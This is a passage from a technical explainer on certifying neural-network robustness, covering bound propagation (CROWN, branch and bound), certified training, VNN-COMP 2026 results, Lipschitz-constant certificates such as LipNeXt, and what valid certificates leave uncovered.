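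The lines depend on the interval [l, u] in which the unit's input z can lie:

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on, and both lines are z itself.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off, and both lines are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1.

In the undecided case, the ReLU curve and the upper line enclose a triangle, and the size of this triangle determines how much precision the method can lose. CROWN then works backwards from the output. Wherever a unit enters with a positive weight, its lower line takes its place, and wherever it enters with a negative weight, its upper line does. After the last substitution, what remains is w·x + c. Its minimum over all changes of size up to ε follows from the rule for linear classifiers:

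w·x + c − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At (1, 0.5), both units are on for every ε up to 0.25, so the lines are exact and the substitution gives −x₁ + 3x₂. The weight of x₁ is 1 − 2 = −1 because the substitution includes the cancellation that IBP doesn't account for. The bound is 0.5 − 4ε, which gives the exact radius of 0.125. The same formula works for the other norms. In ℓ2, the bound is 0.5 − √10·ε, which gives the exact radius of 0.158.

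CROWN loses precision once a unit is undecided. In the same network at (1, 1.2), x₁ − x₂ = −0.2 and the second unit is off. Changing both inputs by more than 0.1 can turn it on, so the unit is undecided for ε above 0.1. Its upper line then gives f ≥ 2.4 − 4ε, which certifies a radius of 0.6. The true minimum of f is 2.6 − 4ε for ε above 0.2, so the minimum distortion is 0.65. IBP certifies a radius of only 0.433.

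The slope of the lower line can be chosen. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave it the same slope as the upper line. CROWN picks the slope for each unit separately, which raised certified radii by up to 26% in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes step by step, much as training improves weights. CROWN also handles units with curved response functions, such as the sigmoid. It computed a bound for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

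### Branch and bound

At (1, 1.2) with ε = 0.62, CROWN's lower bound is −0.08. The bound reaches this value at the input (0.38, 0.58), but there the real network gives 0.96, so the input is no counterexample and the claim is still open. Branch and bound settles such cases by splitting an undecided unit into its two states and bounding each state separately:

- If the second unit is off, then f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.96.
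- If it is on, then f = −x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least 0.12.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases and both bounds are positive, so the claim holds. At ε = 0.66 the second bound drops to −0.04. This time the network does output −0.04, at the input (1.66, 0.54), so the claim is false and the verifier has a counterexample.

In a larger network, a case may stay open after one split. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and repeatedly takes one and computes its bound. If the bound is positive, the case is closed. Otherwise, a selection rule picks another undecided unit to split, and the two resulting cases go onto the list. The claim is proved when the list is empty. Once every unit in a case has a fixed state, the network is linear there, so if the bound is still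 negative, the claim is false. Most tools also run attacks, which often find a counterexample much sooner.

The procedure is complete, but with K undecided units it may have to examine 2ᴷ cases. Fifty undecided units give about 10¹⁵ cases, and an image network can have thousands of such units. Much of the progress in verification has come from settling cases early. Ren and colleagues report that the search trees of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, contained 163 to 2,535 cases on five image networks. They observed that the bound nearly always rises with each further split, so their tool splits several units at once, skips the cases in between and backtracks if it has split too many. On 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

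No such improvement is likely to remove the exponential worst case, because exact verification is NP-hard. A fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle for which nobody knows a fast general method. In 3-SAT, the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns such puzzles into ReLU networks. One way to build the network is as follows:

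1. Give it one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Add one unit per clause. For "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. Let the second output add up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the output exposes any input that is neither true nor false.

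The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. A verifier that proves no such input exists therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Verifiers have also improved on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 units. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that the exact verifier Reluplex could need several hours to find one minimum distortion for a network of that size. The original checks of ten safety properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of these checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

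### From a yes or no to a radius

Even CROWN's formula does not usually give the radius directly, because ε also determines which units are undecided and which lines bound them. An engineer therefore has to test several values of ε. The standard method is bisection, which starts with an interval containing the radius, tests its midpoint and keeps the half in which the result changes from certified to uncertified.

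For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), the lower end can be 0. The upper end can be 0.5, where a search along x₁ alone finds a flip. With IBP as the verifier, the first five tests run as follows:

| ε tested | IBP bound | Verdict | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.0 | not certified | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | −0.25 | not certified | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.125 | certified | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
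| 0.0938 | −0.063 | not certified | 0.0625 to 0.0938 |
| 0.0781 | 0.031 | certified | 0.0781 to 0.0938 |

Ten tests narrow the interval to less than 0.0005. The engineer reports the lower end because that value has passed the test. A complete verifier can speed up the search, because any counterexample it finds at distance d lowers the upper end to d.

The reported radius is valid even if the verifier's results are inconsistent across values of ε. For example, a verifier with a time limit may time out at one value and succeed at a larger one. Bisection may then return a smaller radius than the verifier could have proved.

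Tests take longest at radii close to the minimum distortion. The smallest margin there is almost zero, so a slightly loose bound can't prove robustness, and an attack has very few adversarial examples to find. Ten tests that each run to a 1,000-second limit take almost three hours for one image. Published comparisons therefore mostly fix one radius, such as 2/255, and count how many images pass.

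### Training a network to be easier to bound

A verifier may fail to prove or disprove robustness at almost every input for a network trained only on adversarial examples, like the teacher network of Melis and colleagues. Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training objective.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. Training for robustness would ideally lower the worst loss in the perturbation set, but computing that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which may be lower than the worst loss. IBP training computes a loss from the lower bounds on the margins, and this loss is never lower than the worst loss. Gowal and colleagues mixed the IBP loss with the ordinary loss, starting with the ordinary loss alone and shifting to the IBP loss as ε grew to its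 final value over hundreds of passes through the data.

Newer methods combine IBP with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

A similar method, SABR, runs IBP on a small box around an adversarial example instead of on the full perturbation set. With both methods, the training loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

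The share of IBP in the mix can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered α, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, produces the best networks. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Tighter relaxations make the loss jump when weights change slightly, which hampers training. IBP training also pushes the weights towards values for which the intervals lose little precision, so the bound is much tighter on the finished network than on an ordinarily trained one.

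The price is ordinary accuracy. The next table compares networks of the same design, trained by Melis and colleagues either on adversarial examples or for certification:

| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Correct, adversarial training | Correct, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
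| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Certification barely reduces accuracy on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it reduces accuracy by more than nine percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and by nearly twenty at 8/255. A person would not notice a change of either size.

Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP that does better at 2/255, with 83.54% of images classified correctly and 66.04% certified. A wider version gets 85.37% correct but only 60.28% certified. The wider network may not be less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. The share of robust answers therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network, and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrow one.

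Progress over time has been slower than individual papers suggest. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained older methods with properly chosen settings, and the newer methods lost much of their lead. Kaulen and colleagues compared whole ranges of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, running 300 training trials per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods did better at 2/255, but at 8/255 all four methods in the main comparison, including plain IBP from 2018, supplied some of the best trade-offs. Melis and colleagues also found little difference at 8/255, with certified accuracy of 35.28% for well-tuned IBP and 35.84% for their new method. The highest figure in their table, 40.39%, is for SortNet, a different kind of network whose design limits how far any change in the input can spread.

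Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. Every method did worse when they chose the settings on separate images. Published certified accuracies therefore probably overstate how many new images a verifier could certify, though each individual certificate can still be correct.

Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP networks in the 2/255 comparison with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged.

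### VNN-COMP 2026

The best public evidence on how well verifiers work comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance gives the tool a network, a claim about it and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the claim or produce a counterexample. The 2026 main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Some instances tested robustness claims for image classifiers, and others tested claims about aircraft, power grids and control systems.

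As in 2025, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150, so a guess pays only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. On each benchmark the best tool's points count as 100 and the other tools' points are scaled to match, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Six of the thirteen tools show the range:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
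| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and several partner institutions. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a technique that feeds the conditions of each split, such as "this unit is on", back into the linear bounds. The tool runs many cases at once on a graphics card and adds further constraints to tighten the bounds. It won or tied for first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks.

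Vibecheck combines many of the same techniques. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates zonotopes. These shapes record which inputs two units have in common, which avoids part of IBP's error.

NeuralSAT solved 89% of a benchmark on sentence classifiers, but 86 penalties reduced its score to zero. The organisers penalised missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so a penalty does not always mean a false proof.

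On image classifiers, α,β-CROWN's results varied widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
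| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Hard cases from certified training | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The solved share counts counterexamples as successes, so it is not a certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, no tool proved any claim. Proposers also selected the images for several benchmarks. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could certify. For the hard cases from certified training, they deliberately included 18 claims that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

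With this selection, the results show what branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 claims and SuperSimple proved none.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGG16. Some of these claims allowed changes to only one pixel, which presumably left few units undecided. A transformer multiplies values computed from the input by one another, and linear bounds are looser for these products than for a ReLU.

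The transformer benchmark also shows a weakness in the scoring. ACT, which placed tenth, reported proofs for all 200 claims, although α,β-CROWN proved only 123 and ACT solved under a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. The proposers had removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, so its score does not establish that all 200 proofs are correct.

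## Computing a certified radius from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. An engineer computes it once for the whole network, whereas a bounding method has to repeat its work for every input. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. For ordinary networks, however, the constants that can be computed are far too large, so useful certificates come from networks designed to have a small constant.

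### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

With two classes, the sign of a single score f decides the class. The score has Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and every change δ,

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

For the sign of f to flip, f must change by at least |f(x)|. Changing the input by a distance r changes f by at most L·r, so the certified radius is |f(x)| / L. For a linear classifier, L is the norm of the weights, so this radius equals the minimum distortion. For a neural network, L is the steepest slope of f anywhere, so the radius is exact only if |f| falls at that rate all the way to the class boundary.

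With more classes, the network returns a list of scores, and the margin M between the top two takes the place of |f(x)|. Suppose the list has constant L in ℓ2, so that a change of size r moves it by a Euclidean length of at most L·r. An attacker closes the margin by lowering the top score by some amount a and raising the runner-up by b, subject to √(a² + b²) ≤ L·r. The sum a + b is largest when both equal L·r/√2, which closes the margin by √2·L·r. Hence

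certified radius = M / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify networks with little computation. The factor depends on the norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives it as 2^(1−1/p) for an ℓp norm. This is 1 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ∞, because in ℓ∞ both scores can move by the full L·r at once.

Looking at each pair of classes separately often gives a larger radius. If the last layer is linear, the gap between the scores of classes A and B depends only on the difference between their weights, w_A − w_B. If w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.8, 0.6), that difference has length 0.63. The general formula instead uses √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer, which is √2 × 1.34 = 1.90, so the pairwise radius is three times as large. The engineer has to check every rival class, because the runner-up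 in score may not be the closest in distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses this pairwise check with an allowance for rounding errors. The check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray ran it on all 500,000 test cases of the tabular data set HIGGS.

A large margin M does not by itself imply a large certified radius, because the radius also depends on the Lipschitz constant L. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing all scores by the same number divides both M and L by that number and leaves the radius unchanged. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

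The radius from randomized smoothing follows the same rule. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p_A) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier, even a network whose own Lipschitz constant is large. With two classes, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero where the vote is tied, so dividing it by 1/σ gives the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

### The product bound

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so the standard shortcut is to multiply the constants of its layers, which gives an upper bound. If one layer magnifies a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they magnify it by at most 6. In ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU has constant 1. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) computed such bounds for an image network and noted that a small bound rules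 out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that any exist.

In the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first layer has weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and multiplies the length of every vector by √2. The output weights (1, −2) have length √5, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of √2 · √5 = √10. At x = (1, 0.5), where f = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√10 = 0.158, which equals the minimum ℓ2 distortion.

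The bound is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally, so the direction the output is most sensitive to gets the full factor of √2. Both units also stay on between x and the boundary, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. At (1, 1.2) the second unit is off and the slope is only √2, but the Lipschitz constant is still √10. The certified radius there is 2.2/√10 = 0.70, below the minimum distortion of 0.82.

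The ℓ∞ bound is loose even at (1, 0.5). A layer's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, which is 2 for the first layer and 3 for the second. The true radius is 0.125, but the product of 6 gives only 0.083. Interval bound propagation gave the same radius, and both methods fall short because the two units share their inputs.

This kind of error multiplies across the layers of a deep network. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 · 2 = 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million. ReLU can add to the error, and *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) shows that the bound may be looser by a further factor at every activation layer.

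*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares layer-by-layer bounds for two trained image networks with the largest magnification found among sampled inputs. For AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest observed value was 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 9.67 trillion and 0.048. The sampled values are only lower bounds on the true constants, so part of each gap may exist because the sampling missed larger values. A radius computed with the GoogLeNet bound would still be too small to be useful.

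Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, obtain tighter bounds by bounding the slope only near the given input, which lets them leave out units that stay off. Luo and colleagues report that exact methods work only for small networks, and that CLEVER, which estimates the local constant from samples, gives no certificate.

Another approach is to train the network to have a larger certified radius. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius they want. Training can then lower the loss by widening the margins or by reducing L. On a small image classifier, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius exceeds 0.97, the median distance at which an attack had fooled the ordinarily trained version. The product bound also became much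 tighter, falling from 40 times the steepest slope that a search could find to about 1.4 times. On a 16-layer network that reads house numbers, however, the median certified radius was only 0.029.

### Orthogonal layers

The two-unit example suggests making every linear layer stretch all directions equally, so that these layers add no looseness to the product bound. A square matrix with this property is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth.

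Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would also bring the constant down to 1, but directions that a layer stretches less would then shrink. A direction that shrinks to 80% in each of 32 layers ends up less than a thousandth of its original length. Differences between classes and the gradients used in training shrink in the same way. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies orthogonal layers to object detection, therefore keeps all the stretching factors close to 1. ReLU has a similar fault because it erases negative values, so many of these networks use activation functions that preserve length, such as sorting values in pairs.

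Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weights orthogonal during training:

- **A penalty in the loss** pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. The matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly 1.
- **A conversion formula** turns any matrix into an orthogonal one. For example, exp(A − Aᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix A, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. Most published methods work this way, and they have to apply the formula in every layer at every training step.
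- **A special optimiser** starts with orthogonal matrices and moves only to other orthogonal matrices.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses a special optimiser. The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary training step leaves it. LipNeXt takes each step as follows:

1. Compute the usual gradient, which says how each weight should change to lower the loss.
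2. Remove the part that points off the manifold. The rest determines a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A.
3. Multiply the current weights by exp(A). This factor is orthogonal, so the new weights are too.

In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by an angle θ. It takes a lot of computation for large matrices, but training steps are small, so LipNeXt can replace it with the first few terms of its series, I + A + A²/2. At θ = 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. The optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data so that these errors don't accumulate.

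An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of values, such as the red in a photograph) preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses the sign of its values. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges.

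LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions and shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Orthogonal matrices then mix the shifted channels with the others. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, while shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%.

LipNeXt is not a transformer because attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. The products that loosen linear bounds on transformers also make attention's slope grow without limit as the input grows. Researchers have proposed modified versions of attention with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

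### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

LipNeXt's main rivals on ImageNet are two smaller convolutional networks. LiResNet penalises its estimated constant during training, and BRONet uses a conversion formula. Some versions also trained on additional images produced by a diffusion model. All radii are in ℓ2:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Correct / certified at 36/255 | Correct / certified at 1 |
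|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt is eight percentage points ahead, but the comparison is with a single, much smaller network. At radius 36/255, it leads the best BRONet by half a point, with about 23 times as many parameters but without generated images. The smaller radius allows only small changes, such as one pixel value changing by 36 of its 255 steps or 1,296 values changing by one step each.

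Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so no single LipNeXt model achieves both 57.0% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. A network trained for the larger radius needs wider margins, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs is 16 percentage points lower.

In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width of the layers still raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going beyond 32 layers added little. The simple operations also keep training fast. The one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data on eight graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet.

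On CIFAR-10, the training data matter more than the design. The table includes AOL, an earlier network with nearly orthogonal layers:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Correct | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
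| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At nearly equal size and without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 to 12 points. Without them, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, each further gain of the same size needs twice as many additional images as the last.

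No deterministic method published later in 2026 appears to have beaten LipNeXt on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines Lipschitz layers with random noise and reports higher certified accuracy than two older Lipschitz networks, LOT and SLL. Its guarantee applies to scores averaged over the noise, and a user can only estimate those averages by sampling.

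### The three methods compared

| | Adding noise | Bounding each layer | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Has a small probability of error; covers the vote over noisy copies | Deterministic; covers the network itself | Deterministic; covers the network itself |
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞, though others work | ℓ2, though others work |
| Cost per input | Typically 100,000 runs of the network | From about two runs (intervals) to 1,000 seconds or more (branch and bound) | One run |
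| Access needed | Inputs and outputs only | Weights | Weights once, then only scores |
| Special training | Tolerance to noise, or a denoiser in front | Optional for small networks, usually necessary for large ones | Necessary in practice |

Randomized smoothing still performs much better than Lipschitz methods at large ℓ2 radii on photographs. In 2022, a smoothed classifier reached 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz methods often certify smaller radii than smoothing and support fewer network designs. In an appendix on smoothing, Hu and colleagues reply that smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer. A Lipschitz network can certify a full test set in little more time than it takes to classify it, and it can return a radius with every answer in daily use.

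Bounding methods do better in ℓ∞. Tsuzuku and colleagues' median ℓ2 radius of 1.02 corresponds to only 0.036 in ℓ∞, and they acknowledge that a bounding method had certified over 94% of examples at a radius of 0.1 with the same network design.

The choice of method also depends on whether a company can replace its model. Layer-by-layer verification often works on a small network already in service without changing its weights, but a useful Lipschitz certificate generally requires training a new network. An outside tester with only black-box access can't use any of the three methods to certify the model's own answers, since smoothing certifies only the majority vote over noisy copies of an input.

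## What a valid certificate leaves open

A valid certificate does not establish that the classifier's answer is right, and it holds only for the trained network that was checked. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for the rounding that computers do.

### Certified wrong answers

The certified radius bounds the distance to any change of class, so Cullen and colleagues object when papers present it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest change of class may be to the correct one.

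Suppose a lender uses the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where class A means "will default" and class B means "will repay". For an applicant whose true records are (1, 0.5), the network outputs A with a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.125. The applicant instead submits (1.2, 0.3), changing each value by 0.2. Now f = −0.3, so the network outputs B with a certified radius of 0.3/4 = 0.075. Both certificates are valid, but the lender sees only the second, which is identical to the one an honest applicant with records (1.2, 0.3) would get.

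Altered inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, since many attacks stop soon after they cross the class boundary. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. An attacker can get a larger radius by moving the input further past the boundary.

The certificate is more useful if the lender knows how much an applicant could have changed the records. If the limit is 0.05, the true records lie within the certified radius of 0.075 around the submitted ones, so the network would have given the true records the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

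Cullen and colleagues consider the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same class, with a constant vote share of 0.75. With two classes, the smoothing formula gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ, for every input. A lender using this classifier would have a valid certificate for every applicant, even though the classifier's output would provide no information about them.

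One reply is that certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier scores no more than the share of inputs in its one class. The gap between certified share and certified accuracy can be large for real networks too. On HIGGS, a physics data set with two classes, Murray reports that an exact-arithmetic check certified 82.88% of test cases, but only 62.69% were both certified and correct. Nearly a quarter of the certificates were therefore for wrong answers, compared with 22% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on handwritten digits.

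A deployed classifier's predictions cannot be checked against labels when they are made. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only months or years after the decision, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The lender also cannot know that its applications are unaltered, as researchers can with their test inputs. Certified accuracy therefore gives the lender an average from past data, and the certificate for a new applicant does not show whether the prediction is correct.

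Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can still improve security, but they expect users' overconfidence to cancel the benefit. They argue for this prediction but give no data on users. They also warn that published certificates can help an attacker by narrowing down where adversarial examples may lie.

### Changes outside the norm ball

Some harmless-looking changes are very large in every norm. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a tenth of the full range changes each of its 150,528 values by 0.1, so the change has an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8. The largest radius in the ImageNet results above is 3.0. Geometric changes also produce large norms. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel inverts every pixel. Rotation does this to many pixels along the edges of objects.

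A verifier can cover such changes directly because they depend on only a few numbers. A uniform change in brightness adds the same amount b to every input, so it can be written as a linear layer whose only input is b. In the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), the first sum becomes 1.5 + 2b and the second stays at 0.5, so f = 0.5 + 2b. The answer remains A for every b above −0.25. The ℓ∞ radius is only 0.125 because the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which a uniform shift can't do.

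Rotation is harder to bound because calculating each new pixel value involves sines and cosines of the angle and a blend of neighbouring pixels. One solution is to divide the range of angles into small intervals and bound every pixel's value over each interval.

Researchers have also certified robustness to other sets of perturbations. Ladner and colleagues cite work on camera motion and on word substitutions in text, where the set lists the permitted replacements for each word. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates for edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) lists Wasserstein distance and perceptual metrics as alternatives for images. Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move and how far, so shifting an object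 slightly counts as a small change. Perceptual metrics are meant to measure how different two images look to a person.

A certificate for one set of perturbations may offer little protection against another, even when both sets are norm balls. An ℓ1 radius of 0.3 on ten numeric fields guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.03, because moving every field by 0.03 gives a total change of 0.3. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, for d inputs, an ℓp radius of r guarantees an ℓq radius of r·d^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger than p, and of r if q is smaller.

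Loan records raise a different problem, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the embedding gap. A program may store "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but verifiers usually allow every value in between, because treating 0 and 1 as separate cases takes a lot of computation. Ten such fields have 1,024 combinations. Verification may then fail because of a counterexample at 0.97, a value that no application can contain. If the radius is small, the certificate can also leave out values that applications do contain. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around 0 does not contain 1, so the certificate does not cover an applicant who lies about owning a home.

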